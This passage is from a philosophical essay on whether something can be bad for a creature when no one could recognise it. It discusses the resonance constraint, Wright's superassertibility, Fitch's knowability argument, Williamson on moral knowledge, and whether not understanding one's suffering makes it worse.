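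This seems to answer Enoch's charge that subjectivists have no reason of their own for adding information, but it doesn't show that they are right about harm. Sobel says he offers the ice cream example only to show that such a procedure needn't be rigged, and he grants that subjectivism is much more contentious outside matters of taste. The disagreement affects what role understanding plays. On Enoch's view, the better-informed wife's distress could at most help us discover that her marriage is bad for her, whereas for a subjectivist the fact that she would be distressed is part of what makes it bad.

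### Whether anyone could be fully informed

In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the ideal behind these theories as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in every life a person might lead. She doubts that this ideal can do what philosophers want. Norlin (1995) sets out two objections in a review of her article.

One problem is that a person may not care what her advisor wants. For example, a woman may freely tell her friends about their faults with no idea how much this hurts them. To know everything about her situation, her advisor must know what the friends feel, which requires empathy. The advisor may then want her to be gentler. But the woman has no empathy, so this advice may leave her cold, and Railton said a person's good must not do that. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her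 to order the chocolate pie.

Rosati also objects that a fully informed advisor may be impossible. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness, the advisor would have to appreciate each from the inside. Normal people can appreciate a life in that way only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could become either sort at will might have no settled character left on which to base a preference between the two lives. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very puzzling to imagine.

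Sobel had raised a similar problem in 1994. An advisor who has to know what each of her possible first kisses would be like can't learn this by experiencing them all, because after the first one she has already been kissed. Sobel added, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations the theory idealises away help shape how we value things at all. In 2009 he still thought that informed-desire theories were the most plausible available.

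The impossibility objection is a bigger problem for the full ideal-advisor theory than for the constraint. The theory can measure how much a woman's marriage harms her only by ranking the life she has against the life she would otherwise have had, and appreciating each life may require a different sensibility. The constraint only requires us to ask whether she would mind her husband's contempt if she recognised it. The objection about empathy applies to both, because acquiring information might change who she is and so make her mind things.

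### The contented man

Nagel's contented brain-damaged man seems to be a direct counterexample. Most people think his injury was a misfortune for him, but no information could make him mind it, because he can't take the information in.

A defender of the constraint might ask how the man would react if he had his intelligence back as well as the facts. He would presumably be appalled at how he had been living. But this test changes his mental capacities as well as what he knows, so we need a rule about which changes in capacity to allow. Without one, we could show that a cat is badly off for being unable to read by imagining how it would feel about this if it had a scholar's mind.

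Another reply appeals to what he cared about before the injury. In discussing extreme pain, Kelley suggests that the attitude that makes a state bad for someone can come earlier than the state itself. The man would once have dreaded ending up like this. But earlier attitudes don't usually determine whether a later state is bad for someone. If a student who dreads becoming an accountant becomes one and enjoys it, her old dread doesn't make her life worse. The defender can say that the student changed her mind, whereas the injured man lost the ability to have an opinion on the matter. That is a real difference, but he still has likes and dislikes, and judged by those he is doing well.

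A better reply is that something can be a loss for someone even if he doesn't mind it. Kelley, following Shelly Kagan, distinguishes the absence of a good from a *robust bad*, which he defines as a state that directly lowers well-being and can take it below zero. Agony is a robust bad. The end of a pleasure also lowers well-being, but it can't take anyone below zero on its own. The man's injury may have harmed him by depriving him of work, conversation and love. Suppose that his remaining years contain 20 units of well-being and would have contained 60 without the injury. The counterfactual account then gives a harm of 40 units. He would have cared about all the goods he lost, so they pass Railton's test even though he can't mind losing them.

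If this is right, something can harm a person even though she could never mind it. The constraint on harm applies only to robust bads, while a loss has to be the loss of something she would have cared about. Anyone who thinks it is bad in itself for an adult to live like an infant, apart from what he is missing, still has to reject the constraint.

### Lambs, newborns and extreme pain

A lamb cannot be fully informed, because an animal that understood its circumstances and weighed its options would hardly be a lamb any more, and we could learn little from its wishes about what is bad for lambs. Kelley avoids this problem by relying on simple attitudes. A lamb with a broken leg is already averse to its pain, without any extra information, and that aversion is enough of a negative connection.

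Kelley thinks the same simple attitudes should be the relevant ones for adults. Eden Lin argued that theories based on sophisticated attitudes, such as the belief that something is bad for you, go wrong about newborns, because they either imply that nothing can harm a newborn or require a separate theory for newborns without a reason for treating them separately. Theories based on aversions avoid this problem, because newborns plausibly have aversions. Kelley also sets aside theories that appeal to an idealised self, citing recent arguments that subjectivists don't need one. But without some idealisation, it is harder to say that the wife who mistakes contempt for affection is suffering anything bad in itself.

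Pain is a further reason to doubt that the constraint is as plausible for harms as for goods. Gwen Bradford thinks that pain is bad because of how it feels, unless the sufferer has a positive attitude that cancels the badness. People may have such an attitude to the pain of eating very spicy food or swimming in a freezing lake. So, on her view, a pain can be bad for someone who has no negative attitude to it. She suggests that some pain is so intense that it leaves no room in the mind for any attitude. If so, a theory on which pain is bad only if the sufferer minds it would fail to count some of the worst pains as bad.

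Kelley replies that someone in overwhelming pain may still have a primitive aversion to it, or that an earlier aversion could make the pain bad. The second suggestion doesn't cover a newborn whose first pain is overwhelming, so his case depends on the first. He also answers the objection that pain is bad simply because it hurts. He says the feeling explains why we dislike pain, and our dislike explains why it is bad. He doubts that common sense supports either this explanation or Bradford's more direct one over the other.

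Kelley also argues that a problem Lin raised about goods has no counterpart for harms. Lin compares a baby whose father cuddles him with a baby in total isolation whom a machine gives exactly the same experiences. The two have the same desires, all of them for experiences, so a desire theory must say that they are equally well off. Lin thinks the first baby is better off. Kelley imagines one baby who is really tortured and another who feels the same agony from a simulation with no malice behind it. If he had to choose one of these lives for a newborn, he would flip a coin. Most people would probably agree. Kelley takes this as some reason to doubt Lin's verdict about the cuddled baby, since he expects good and bad to be symmetrical. Someone more confident that the cuddled baby is better off could instead conclude that good and bad are not symmetrical.

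### Harms too complex to take in

Suppose that thousands of institutions each treat a woman slightly unfairly, through so many interacting rules that no human could grasp the whole pattern. If this is bad for her because it makes her poor and anxious, then she already minds the results, and only the mechanism that produces them is too complex to grasp. The case challenges the constraint only if the pattern is bad for her in itself.

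A person could certainly mind being told that a vast set of rules treats her as worth less than other people, but she would be reacting to a one-line summary of the pattern. On Sobel's account, we should ask whether she would still be averse to the pattern if she understood it accurately. To find out, we would have to give her a mind larger than any human being's. It is unclear why that mind's reactions should settle what is bad for her, just as it is unclear why the reactions of a cat with a scholar's understanding should settle what is bad for ordinary cats.

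Norlin mentions a more modest kind of theory, which Rosati might accept, on which full information means everything the person is capable of knowing. On this version of the constraint, nothing can be a robust bad for a woman if minding it would take knowledge she is incapable of having. If there is no limit on what her informed self can know, some robust bads might be beyond all human understanding. Railton's phrase "rational and aware" doesn't settle which version to prefer.

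### Versions that hedonists can accept

Philosophers have often used the resonance constraint against hedonists and other objectivists, who think that some things are good or bad for us whatever our attitudes to them. Alwood and Fanciullo both argue that objectivists can accept the constraint once we state it properly.

Alwood thinks that nobody should accept this view as a ban on alienation. He describes John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When John gets something else he wanted, he insists that it did nothing for him. Someone who thinks that satisfying desires is good for people must say that John has benefited but is alienated from the benefit. Any other theory of well-being will face a similar case, because people can be dogmatically wrong about what is good for them.

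Alwood prefers a version of this view on which nothing can be good for a person if it leaves her emotionally cold. He takes this to be a stricter form of the experience requirement, the claim that a person's life can't get better or worse unless her experience does. A hedonist can agree, since pleasure doesn't leave anyone cold. Railton's own theory fails the test, because a man can get what his informed self would want for him and feel nothing.

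Fanciullo reaches a similar position by a different argument. He imagines someone who spends her whole life enjoying food, dancing and books but happens not to value enjoyment. Her life still seems better for her than one spent staring blankly at a wall, so he thinks it is too strict to require that people value what is good for them. Requiring only that they are motivated to get it would be too lenient. Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, though he finds nothing appealing about radios or about turning them on. Turning one on does him no good. Fanciullo therefore proposes that a thing is good in itself for someone only if having it involves some positive feeling on her part. All the goods on Guy Fletcher's list meet this condition, including achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Knowledge does not meet it, because a person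 can know something that does not engage her at all.

The two proposals differ on the secret betrayal. Alwood's implies that it does the victim no harm as long as her experience stays the same. Fanciullo's allows that it may harm her. Having a loyal friend involves affection on her side, so loyal friendship can be good for her, and the betrayal can take it away without her noticing.

Both proposals require feelings that a person actually has, or would have had if she had not lost something good. They drop Railton's condition about what she would find compelling if she were rational and aware. A hedonist who accepts either proposal can say that John's toothache is bad for him even if John is certain that it is good for his soul and no argument or information would ever change his mind.

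## The view that no moral truth lies beyond all recognition

Even if everyone overlooks a harm, somebody may have been able to notice it. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, defends an account of morality on which human beings could, at least in principle, recognise every moral truth. Unlike the resonance constraint, which ties badness to what the victim would mind, Wright's account ties it to what a careful judge, who can be anyone, could be justified in believing.

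### The comparison with comedy

People disagree about what is funny, sometimes hopelessly, and Wright observes that in such cases we hesitate to call either opinion true. But it seems to make no sense to say that a situation is definitely funny if no human being, however good their sense of humour, could ever find it so. A cat's fall off a piano in an empty house may well be funny even though nobody sees it, because anyone in the room would have laughed.

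In other subjects, many people accept that some truths might escape us. Wright's example is science, where two groups of theorists with different starting points might each follow the best scientific method without mistakes and still arrive at incompatible theories, so finding the truth would be partly luck. He thinks many people would group morality with comedy instead, and would see little sense in the idea that the moral quality of a situation might be beyond "an ordinarily receptive, careful moral thinker". But he allows that moral truth could easily be out of reach if it depended on the will of God, or on a sum of social benefits too large for anyone to calculate.

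### Superassertibility

Wright wanted to reject moral realism without giving up moral truth. Error theorists give it up, and Wright objects that people who agreed with them could no longer take their own moral opinions seriously. He also thinks expressivists such as Blackburn get moral reasoning wrong. Suppose a woman accepts that stealing is wrong, and that if stealing is wrong then helping thieves is wrong, but denies that helping thieves is wrong. She has made a logical error, but according to Wright, an early version of Blackburn's account implies only that she lacks an attitude she would approve of having.

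Wright proposes instead that truth can consist in different things in different subjects. He compares it with identity, which is a single concept even though what makes things identical varies. A table in the morning and a table in the afternoon are the same table if a continuous path through space and time connects them, while two lines have the same direction if they are parallel. Wright thinks any property can serve as truth in a subject if it obeys a few platitudes, such as that to assert something is to present it as true, and that a claim can be justified without being true.

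For morality, Crispin Wright proposes a property he calls superassertibility. A statement is assertible if the information someone has justifies it. It is superassertible if some state of information justifies it and it stays justified however much anyone adds to that information or improves it. A doctor who believed that newborns felt little pain might have been justified in saying that surgery without anaesthesia did a baby no great harm. Once she learned that babies do feel pain, she lost her justification, so the claim was assertible for a time but never superassertible. It is hard to imagine learning anything that would overturn the opposite claim, that the pain was bad for the baby.

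The American philosopher C. S. Peirce similarly took truth to be what people would be justified in believing at the ideal end of inquiry, when they had all the relevant information. Wright doubts that inquiry has such an end. Superassertibility doesn't require one, because a justification only has to survive an investigation that goes on indefinitely.

The definition still needs an account of what improves a person's information. Harth (2020), in *Irresolvable Disagreement, Objectivist Antirealism and Logical Revision*, points out that this account can't say moral beliefs improve by getting closer to the moral truth. That would be circular, because moral truth is what is being defined. Harth suggests that a person improves her information by learning relevant non-moral facts and by making her beliefs as a whole more coherent. He also requires that people could reach each improved state in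 the actual world.

### What follows for harm

If moral truth is superassertibility, a harm that no careful thinker could ever recognise as bad would not be bad.

1. The claim that the event is bad for Maria is true only if it is superassertible.
2. A claim is superassertible only if someone could reach a state of information that justifies it.
3. Nobody, however careful and well informed, could ever be justified in thinking that the event is bad for Maria.
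4. So the claim that the event is bad for Maria is not true.
5. The claim is true if and only if the event is bad for her.
6. Therefore the event is not bad for her.

The fifth step is another of Wright's platitudes, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny either that moral truth is superassertibility or that an event like the one in step 3 could happen.

There seem to be plenty of such events, because the evidence for a harm can be permanently out of reach. In *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, Hoffmann objects to superassertibility as a general theory of truth by describing truths that no improvement in our information would justify. In one example, which he takes from Hilary Putnam, an extraterrestrial lived somewhere in the universe at some time. We can't travel through all of space and time, so we might never get any evidence of it. Suppose the extraterrestrial died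 in agony. The argument about Maria would imply that its agony wasn't bad for it, which is absurd, because distance from us can't make agony less bad.

Wright has a good answer, because his proposal covers only moral truth. Whether the extraterrestrial existed and what it felt are not moral questions, so he can let the answers be true in whatever way facts about the physical world and minds are true. The moral claim is that agony is bad for any creature that feels it, and we can recognise that from where we are. Together with the fact that the extraterrestrial was in agony, this claim implies that it was badly off. The example of the unwitnessed cat suggests the same division, since a fall can be funny even if nobody could ever find out that it happened.

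The same answer works for the counterfactual account of harm. Whether moving to another city at age six harmed Maria overall depends on how her life would otherwise have gone, which may be impossible to discover. But the missing facts are which friends she would have made and what she would have enjoyed, not whether friendship and enjoyment are good for her.

With this restriction, Wright's view is that nothing bad in a life could be permanently hidden from someone who knew all the relevant non-moral facts about it and thought about them carefully enough. This rules out a life in which some feature is terrible for the person living it, although people could know everything she felt, wanted and lost, and think about it forever, without having any reason to call that feature bad. A realist who believes in stance-independence has to allow that there might be such a feature. Perhaps people can't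 grasp some kinds of badness, just as dogs can't grasp long division. The best candidates for such badness would be things like the enormous pattern of slightly unfair rules described earlier, but even there, a short summary might be enough to justify a person in calling the pattern bad.

### The demand about disagreement

Wright thinks realists take on two obligations when they say that moral beliefs represent independent facts. One is to accept that, except in vague cases, two people can't disagree about a moral question unless at least one of them has gone wrong somewhere, for instance through confusion, ignorance or prejudice. He compares this to photography. If two photographs of a scene show incompatible things, at least one of the cameras was faulty or misused.

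Suppose a farmer and a philosopher disagree about whether a painless death is bad for a lamb. They agree about what lambs can feel and want and how long this one would have lived, and both have heard all the arguments. The realist has to say that one of them still has some defect in their thinking, and has to say the same about every dispute of this kind. Wright doubts that anyone who has studied the long-running disputes over the moral status of animals, sexual morality or mercy killing will find this believable. Many disputes about harm seem just as hard to resolve, including the one between Epicureans and their critics over whether death is bad for the person who dies.

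Realists can reply that good thinking doesn't guarantee true conclusions. Harth develops this reply from a suggestion by Folke Tersman. A person may reason impeccably from considered judgments that happen to be unsuitable, or draw a conclusion that her evidence supports but doesn't prove, and so reach a false belief through no fault of her own. On this view, the truth about the lamb might be accessible to some faultless thinkers but not all. A realist who takes this view gives up the comparison with cameras but still holds that the facts are independent.

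Wright's own position is harder to defend against the same dispute. If the farmer and the philosopher could each stay justified however much they learned, then "death is bad for the lamb" and "death is not bad for the lamb" would both be superassertible and therefore both true, which is a contradiction. Wright could avoid it by making superassertibility relative to a starting point, but in a later passage that Harth quotes, he concedes that this would be "a kind of relativity of truth". That would be a large concession. The neighbours of the girl whose village sees no use for girls' reading might keep improving their beliefs without ever having to change their minds about her, and it would then be true from their starting point that she had missed nothing.

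Harth finds it plausible that the farmer and the philosopher would each notice that the other was just as careful and stop claiming to know, but shows that this doesn't help. On Wright's view, if nobody could ever be justified in saying that death is bad for the lamb, then it isn't bad. But if nobody could ever be justified in saying that it is *not* bad, then it isn't the case that it is not bad. These conclusions contradict each other. Harth thinks it would be wishful thinking to insist that all faultless thinkers must eventually agree. He proposes instead that moral claims obey a logic with three truth values, understood in terms of what people can know. Some claims about harm would then be neither true nor false, and the claim about the lamb might be one of them. That fits what Wright says about unresolvable disputes over jokes, but it is a strange view of whether a creature has suffered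 a loss.

### The frozen pond

Wright also demands that moral facts explain something besides moral beliefs. Gilbert Harman had challenged realists to show that moral facts help explain why people have the moral beliefs they do. Wright thinks that even if realists can show this, it isn't enough, because a robust fact affects the world in many ways, most of which don't involve anyone's opinion of it.

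He illustrates this with a layer of ice on a pond, which can explain four kinds of effect. A lamb's pain seems able to explain all four kinds too.

| Kind of effect | The ice explains why | The pain explains why |
|---|---|---|
| On beliefs | someone who sees the pond believes it is frozen | a vet believes the lamb is suffering |
| On creatures that feel but have no concepts | goldfish gather near the bottom | the lamb keeps its weight off one leg |
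| On people as physical agents | someone who steps on the pond slips | a farmer trips over the lamb, which won't get up |
| On inanimate things | a thermometer on the surface reads zero | a sound meter registers the lamb's cry |

By contrast, the fact that a farmer has an obligation to help the lamb might explain why he believes he ought to help. It might also explain why he fetches the vet, but only because he appreciates the obligation. Wright can't think of anything about goldfish, thermometers or slipping people that an obligation explains when no one has noticed the obligation. He thinks obligations by their nature can't have such effects. If they merely happened to have none, they could still be robust facts.

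### Whether badness moves the lamb

Wright's example is an obligation, but badness looks like a more promising example. The lamb has no moral beliefs, yet it favours its leg because the leg hurts, and the hurting is bad. If the badness is part of the explanation, then an evaluative fact affects a creature that cannot appreciate such facts.

The obvious objection is that the lamb's pain explains its behavior, and the badness of the pain seems to add nothing to the explanation. Two biologists who know everything about the lamb's nerves and how its leg feels will make exactly the same predictions about when it will limp, cry or lie down, even if one thinks that pain is bad and the other has the bizarre opinion that it doesn't matter at all.

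A realist can answer by identifying the badness with the pain, or with the way it feels. Then asking whether the pain or its badness moved the lamb would be like asking whether water or H2O put out the fire. The second biologist would have failed to realise that she had already mentioned something bad in her explanation. Hewitt, who identifies badness with a felt quality, could say this, and Massin could say something similar. Wright accepts that his argument should not persuade anyone who reduces moral facts to natural ones, though he wonders what they would gain by doing so.

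A realist who rejects any such identity might argue that most effects have many causes, at different levels of generality. Williamson (2022) makes this point in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, in reply to the suggestion that physical facts, and not an act's wrongness, cause people to believe it was wrong. Onlookers would still have thought a kicking wrong if its exact physical details had been slightly different. So its wrongness may be more closely correlated with their belief than any precise physical description is.

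We can try the same thing with the lamb, which avoids thorns, fire, cold and hunger. These feel quite different from one another, so no description of a single sensation covers them all. "It avoids what is bad for it" does, but "it avoids what feels unpleasant" covers them equally well, and predicts better when what is bad for the lamb differs from what feels unpleasant. Even if a painless early death is bad for a lamb, the lamb will do nothing to avoid it as long as the approach of death is painless too. Williamson's point shows that a physical cause doesn't rule out an evaluative one, but here the more general cause seems to be unpleasantness. Animal pain therefore meets Wright's demand only if its badness consists entirely in how it feels or what the lamb is disposed to avoid.

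### Fitch's argument applied to harm

The most general principle behind views like Wright's is that every truth can be known. In 1945 an anonymous referee sent the logician Frederic Fitch an argument that threatens to refute it. Fitch published a version in 1963, and scholars have since identified the referee as Alonzo Church, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The argument works on any sentence that makes a claim and adds that no one ever knows it, such as "this is a harm and no one ever knows that it is". Here "no one ever knows" means that nobody knows in the past, present or future.

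1. Suppose that this is a harm and no one ever knows that it is.
2. If every truth can be known, then someone could know the whole of what step 1 describes.
3. Imagine that someone does know it. Anyone who knows that two things are both so knows each of them. So she knows that this is a harm, and she knows that no one ever knows that it is.
4. Whatever a person knows is true. So no one ever knows that this is a harm.
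5. But she knows that it is a harm, by step 3. This contradicts step 4, so nobody could know the whole of what step 1 describes.
6. Step 5 contradicts step 2. So if every truth can be known, step 1 is false. It is not the case that this is a harm and no one ever knows that it is.
7. Therefore, if this is a harm, someone at some time knows that it is.

Let *h* be "this is a harm", K mean "someone at some time knows that", and ◇ mean "it is possible that". If every truth can be known, then *h* ∧ ¬K*h* implies ◇K(*h* ∧ ¬K*h*), which implies ◇(K*h* ∧ ¬K*h*). Since it can't be true both that someone at some time knows this is a harm and that no one ever does, *h* ∧ ¬K*h* must be false.

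The argument applies to any harm, so if every truth can be known, no harm goes forever unrecognised. That is plainly false. Many hares must have broken a leg on an empty moor ten thousand years ago and suffered a harm that nobody ever knew about. The principle was only that people *could* recognise every truth, but it implies that someone actually does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* describes this as a collapse of moderate anti-realism into naive idealism. It also reports Williamson's remark that the result is not a paradox but an "embarrassment" to anti-realists who had overlooked a simple counterexample.

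Fitch's argument proves that no one could know the whole sentence "the hare was badly off and no one ever knew it". But somebody could have walked across the moor, found the hare and known that it was badly off, and then the second half of the sentence would have been false. So the argument refutes the principle that every truth can be known, but it doesn't give us a harm whose badness is beyond recognition.

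### The main escapes and what they cost

This suggests restricting the principle. Its defender could say that "the hare's injury is a harm" has to be knowable if it is true, while "the hare's injury is a harm and no one ever knows that it is" doesn't. Step 2 then fails. Wright has a reason to make this exception, because he never claimed that truth is the same in every subject. Someone who had believed that *all* truths are knowable might seem to be making it just to avoid the argument. Whether anyone ever found the hare is a question of history, so Wright's view needn't apply to a sentence that combines history with a moral claim. But he must then accept that there are some truths about harms that nobody could ever know. He also has to explain what makes a mixed sentence true, and the natural answer is that each part is true in its own way.

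Other anti-realists revise the logic. They use intuitionistic logic, which doesn't allow us to infer a claim from the denial of its denial. Without that inference, step 7 doesn't follow from step 6. We can conclude only that if this is a harm, it is not the case that no one ever knows that it is. But step 6 still implies that if no one ever knows that this is a harm, it isn't one. For hares on empty moors, that is as hard to believe as the conclusion the revision was meant to avoid.

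Florio and Murzi argue that revising the logic wouldn't be enough in any case. They give a new proof, from different assumptions, that not all truths are knowable. The proof leaves defenders of the intuitionistic escape with a dilemma, one side of which is to give up anti-realism. Florio and Murzi argue that the same dilemma faces anyone who tries a hierarchical solution, which divides knowledge into levels so that knowing about the hare and knowing about people's knowledge of the hare are different kinds of knowing.

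One could also accept that nobody could know sentences like Fitch's but hold that they are still decidable. *Knowability paradox, decidability solution?* finds this more attractive for people who tie the meaning of a sentence to evidence than for those who tie its truth to evidence, as Wright does for morality. For claims about harm, the restriction seems to require the fewest concessions of the possible replies, since it leaves ordinary logic alone and lets us say that the hare was badly off.

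### Why hidden moral truths seem strange

Realists don't need to escape Fitch's argument, because they don't claim that every truth can be known. But they face a different puzzle, which Sarah McGrath describes in *Ethics: How Hard Can It Be?* (2025). The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. McGrath sees nothing paradoxical in the idea that we might be unable to know whether it is true. Yet many people find it strange that the true moral principles might be inaccessible to minds like ours.

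Anti-realists can fairly easily explain why we might have better access to moral truth than to mathematical truth. If moral truth is constructed from the standards people use to justify moral claims, as Wright suggests, it can't be completely inaccessible to us. A realist believes that moral facts are independent of us. If she thinks we have better access to them than to mathematical facts, she has to explain why without giving up that independence. If she thinks our access is no better, she has to explain why morality has seemed to so many people to be, in some sense, open to view.

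People may feel that moral truth must be accessible because morality is supposed to guide action, and nobody can follow a principle she has no way of discovering. This may be a good reason to doubt that there are unknowable obligations, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that there is unknowable badness. A harm that nobody could recognise couldn't guide anyone's actions, but it might still make someone's life worse. So the feeling may come from thinking about duties, and may not carry over to harms.

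*Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) also questions whether people need moral knowledge to guide them. Clarke-Doane imagines a word, "ought-twin", that picks out a different property from "ought". Perhaps we ought to kill one person to save five, but ought-twin not to. Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide which to act on, so he concludes that knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. He suspects that such knowledge isn't necessary either. To decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can reach him, but not that it would be *good* to help. If Clarke-Doane is right, the use of moral truth in making decisions can't explain why we should be able to recognize it. Likewise, the vet treating the lamb needs to know that it is in pain, but may never need to think about whether pain is bad.

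Realists might instead accept that some moral truths are inaccessible, and argue that moral truth seems accessible because of the examples people think about. The badness of pain is about as accessible as anything could be, and Hewitt would say that we meet it directly whenever something hurts. A person who generalised from pain would naturally expect all badness to be like that, and might be wrong. Wright sees little comfort in believing, if our moral thinking is hopelessly parochial, that there are real moral facts which some cultures, quite possibly ours, are bound to miss. But a person who suspects that she is overlooking some great harm also wants to be able to say what she is afraid of. Wright's view partly lets her do so, because it allows that we are missing a great harm now, as long as further information and reflection could justify someone in recognising it.

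### Williamson's reply to scepticism

If some moral truths might be hidden from us, a sceptic may ask how we know any. According to a standard argument, your belief that slavery is wrong comes from an unreliable process, so you don't know that it is wrong. You could have grown up in a society where everyone accepted slavery and regarded critics as crazy, and you would then have thought that slavery was all right.

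Williamson replies that the same argument would show that we don't know the earth is round. You could have grown up in a society where everyone thought the earth was flat and would have regarded dissenters as crazy. This possibility doesn't threaten our knowledge of the earth's shape, because that society is too different from ours. A critic might say that we rely on real experts about the earth, while that society relies on false ones. Williamson answers that the realist can equally say that we are more morally advanced than the society that accepts slavery. To reject this, the critic would have to assume that we don't know slavery is wrong, which is what she was trying to prove.

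His positive account relies on the idea that knowledge requires safety from error, meaning that a person knows something only if she wouldn't easily have been wrong about it or about something similar. When we correctly believe that it is wrong to torture a political prisoner, we are not normally close to a situation in which we would believe it falsely. He thinks we make such judgments by recognising wrongness in particular cases, much as we recognise rudeness or cruelty, rather than by deducing them from principles. To check the principle that every act of a certain kind is wrong, we would have to imagine such an act and judge whether it was wrong, which already requires the ability to recognise wrongness in a case.

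Williamson also explains why our moral beliefs should be connected with the moral facts. The meaning of "wrong" depends partly on how people use the word, and he thinks the correct interpretation of our moral talk is, roughly, the one on which it expresses the most knowledge. It would therefore be very surprising if we were mistaken about nearly everything we call wrong. If the same is true of "bad for her", a realist has some answer to McGrath's puzzle, which is that our words are about properties we can often detect, even though those properties don't depend on our opinions.

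This supports widespread moral knowledge, but not the claim that people can know every moral truth. Williamson requires people to be reliable only about cases close to the ones they judge, and he notes that a society may miss its own faults while noticing its neighbours'. People could apply the word "harm" correctly to broken legs, betrayals and early deaths, and so know a great deal about harm, even if there were some other harm that no human being could recognise.

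## The view that being unable to understand a harm makes it worse

Many people who agree that a lamb's pain is bad even if no one understands it would still say that a person is worse off if her suffering makes no sense to her. Philosophers, doctors and psychologists have defended versions of this idea that concern different kinds of ignorance. A person may see no purpose in her suffering, have no concept for it, or get no reasons from the people who caused it.

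Ignorance could make a person's suffering worse by increasing either the amount she suffers (*s*) or how bad each unit of suffering is for her (*w*). Her suffering is *w* × *s* units bad. Suppose two women each have back pain amounting to 10 units, *w* is 1, and only one of them has a diagnosis. If the other lies awake wondering whether she has cancer, *s* may rise to 14, making her suffering 14 units bad. Her worry is additional suffering, like the torment of the girl who didn't know why her arms were short. It would be much more surprising if ignorance raised *w*. Then the undiagnosed woman's pain would be worse for her because nobody could explain it, even if she had no extra worry and felt exactly what the other woman felt.

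Ignorance can also harm a person in ways other than suffering, such as by depriving them of the chance of treatment. This is a further harm and does not change *w*.

### Suffering without a purpose

Friedrich Nietzsche claimed in *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887) that people resent "not suffering intrinsically, but the senselessness of suffering". He thought earlier peoples avoided this senselessness by treating suffering as a spectacle. Since some suffering happens where no human can see it, they invented gods who could see in the dark and enjoyed watching. Christianity later gave suffering a place in a plan of salvation.

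At the end of the book, Nietzsche similarly explains the power of the ascetic ideal, which values self-denial above ordinary life. People who accepted it believed that they suffered because they were guilty. The guilt made them suffer more, and more deeply, but he thinks this belief saved them from despair, because any meaning was better than none.

If people preferred more suffering with a meaning to less suffering without one, there would be simpler explanations than that senseless suffering is worse unit for unit. Despair is itself a kind of suffering, and those who escaped it may have suffered less overall despite the guilt. Nietzsche also says that the ideal gave people something to will. Having an aim might be good for a person and make up for a lot of pain without making the pain any less bad.

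Nietzsche was also describing what people object to, and people can object most to something that isn't the worst thing about their situation. He didn't think the priests had found the true explanation of anyone's suffering, either. If a false story comforted people as well as a true one would have, their relief came from *believing* that they understood.

Viktor Frankl, a Viennese psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps, made a more hopeful version of the claim in *Man's Search for Meaning*. An elderly doctor consulted him about severe depression two years after his wife's death. Frankl asked what would have happened if the doctor had died first, and he said that his wife would have suffered terribly. Frankl replied that by outliving her, the doctor had spared her this suffering, though he now had to mourn her. The doctor shook his hand and calmly left. Frankl commented that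 suffering in some way ceases to be suffering once it finds a meaning, such as the meaning of a sacrifice.

At face value, this claim is about *s*. The doctor left feeling better than when he arrived. Frankl also expressed the idea as an equation, D = S − M (despair equals suffering minus meaning). Despair, too, is something a person feels. Frankl insisted that people remove the cause of their suffering if they can, and he called unnecessary suffering masochistic rather than heroic. That advice would be hard to explain if meaning stopped suffering from being bad.

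David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) offers better support for a change in *w*. Velleman imagines two lives that each contain ten years of marital trouble followed by contentment. In one, the couple divorce and the person finds contentment with someone new. In the other, the couple learn from their troubles and stay happily together. He thinks the ten bad years are wasted in the first life but are the foundation of the later happiness in the second, so the same amount of misery can do different amounts of damage to a life as a whole.

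Someone who adds up well-being moment by moment will disagree. But even if Velleman is right, the second life is better because the troubles led to the happiness, and that could have happened without the couple noticing. Perhaps the quarrels taught them both to listen, but each attributes the later happiness to moving house. Velleman's example therefore suggests that it can matter whether suffering leads to something, not that it matters whether anyone understands the connection.

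In *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine* (1982), the American physician Eric Cassell distinguishes pain from suffering, which he defines as severe distress that comes from a threat to a person's intactness. A woman in labour may be in terrible pain without suffering in this sense. According to Cassell, people in pain tend to suffer if the pain overwhelms them, if they think it will never end, if its meaning is dire, or if they don't know where it comes from. Doctors can therefore sometimes relieve suffering by explaining the source of a pain and showing that they can control it, even while the pain continues.

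This too is about how much people suffer, and it gives no general reason to expect that explanations help. Cassell describes a patient who could control the pain in her leg with small doses of codeine as long as she thought it was sciatica. When she learned that it came from a spreading cancer, the pain got worse and she needed far more codeine, even though she now understood the pain better.

Under Cassell's definition, a newborn in agony may not count as suffering, because newborns have no idea of themselves as persons whose future is under threat. We can accept his use of the word as long as we don't conclude that only suffering is bad.

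### Shocks from a stranger

Psychologists have tested whether the meaning of a pain affects how much it hurts. In *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2008) told 48 participants that they were in a study of perception in pairs, and analysed the results for 43 of them. Each participant met a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, and then went to a separate room. The partner would choose whether the participant next judged the pitch of musical tones or received an electric shock to the wrist and rated it on a seven-point scale. The shock was set in advance at a level the participant found very uncomfortable.

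In one group, the partner chose the shock. In the other, the partner chose the tones, but participants knew the experimenters had secretly switched the options, so they would get the shock instead. Everyone saw on a screen what the partner had chosen and what was coming, so nobody was surprised.

The two groups gave similar ratings in the practice rounds, before the partner had any influence. Afterwards the average rating was 3.62 when the partner seemed to intend the shock and 3.00 when she didn't, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Ratings for unintended shocks also fell steadily from round to round as people got used to them, while ratings for intended shocks did not fall.

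The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had so few participants and a p-value of .03. In *The Power of Good Intentions*, Gray went on to ask whether kind intentions have the opposite effect. According to Medical Xpress (2012), three groups received identical shocks from a partner, with one group believing that the partner didn't know about the shocks, and good intentions reduced the pain. This extends the earlier result but isn't an independent check on it, since Gray was involved in both.

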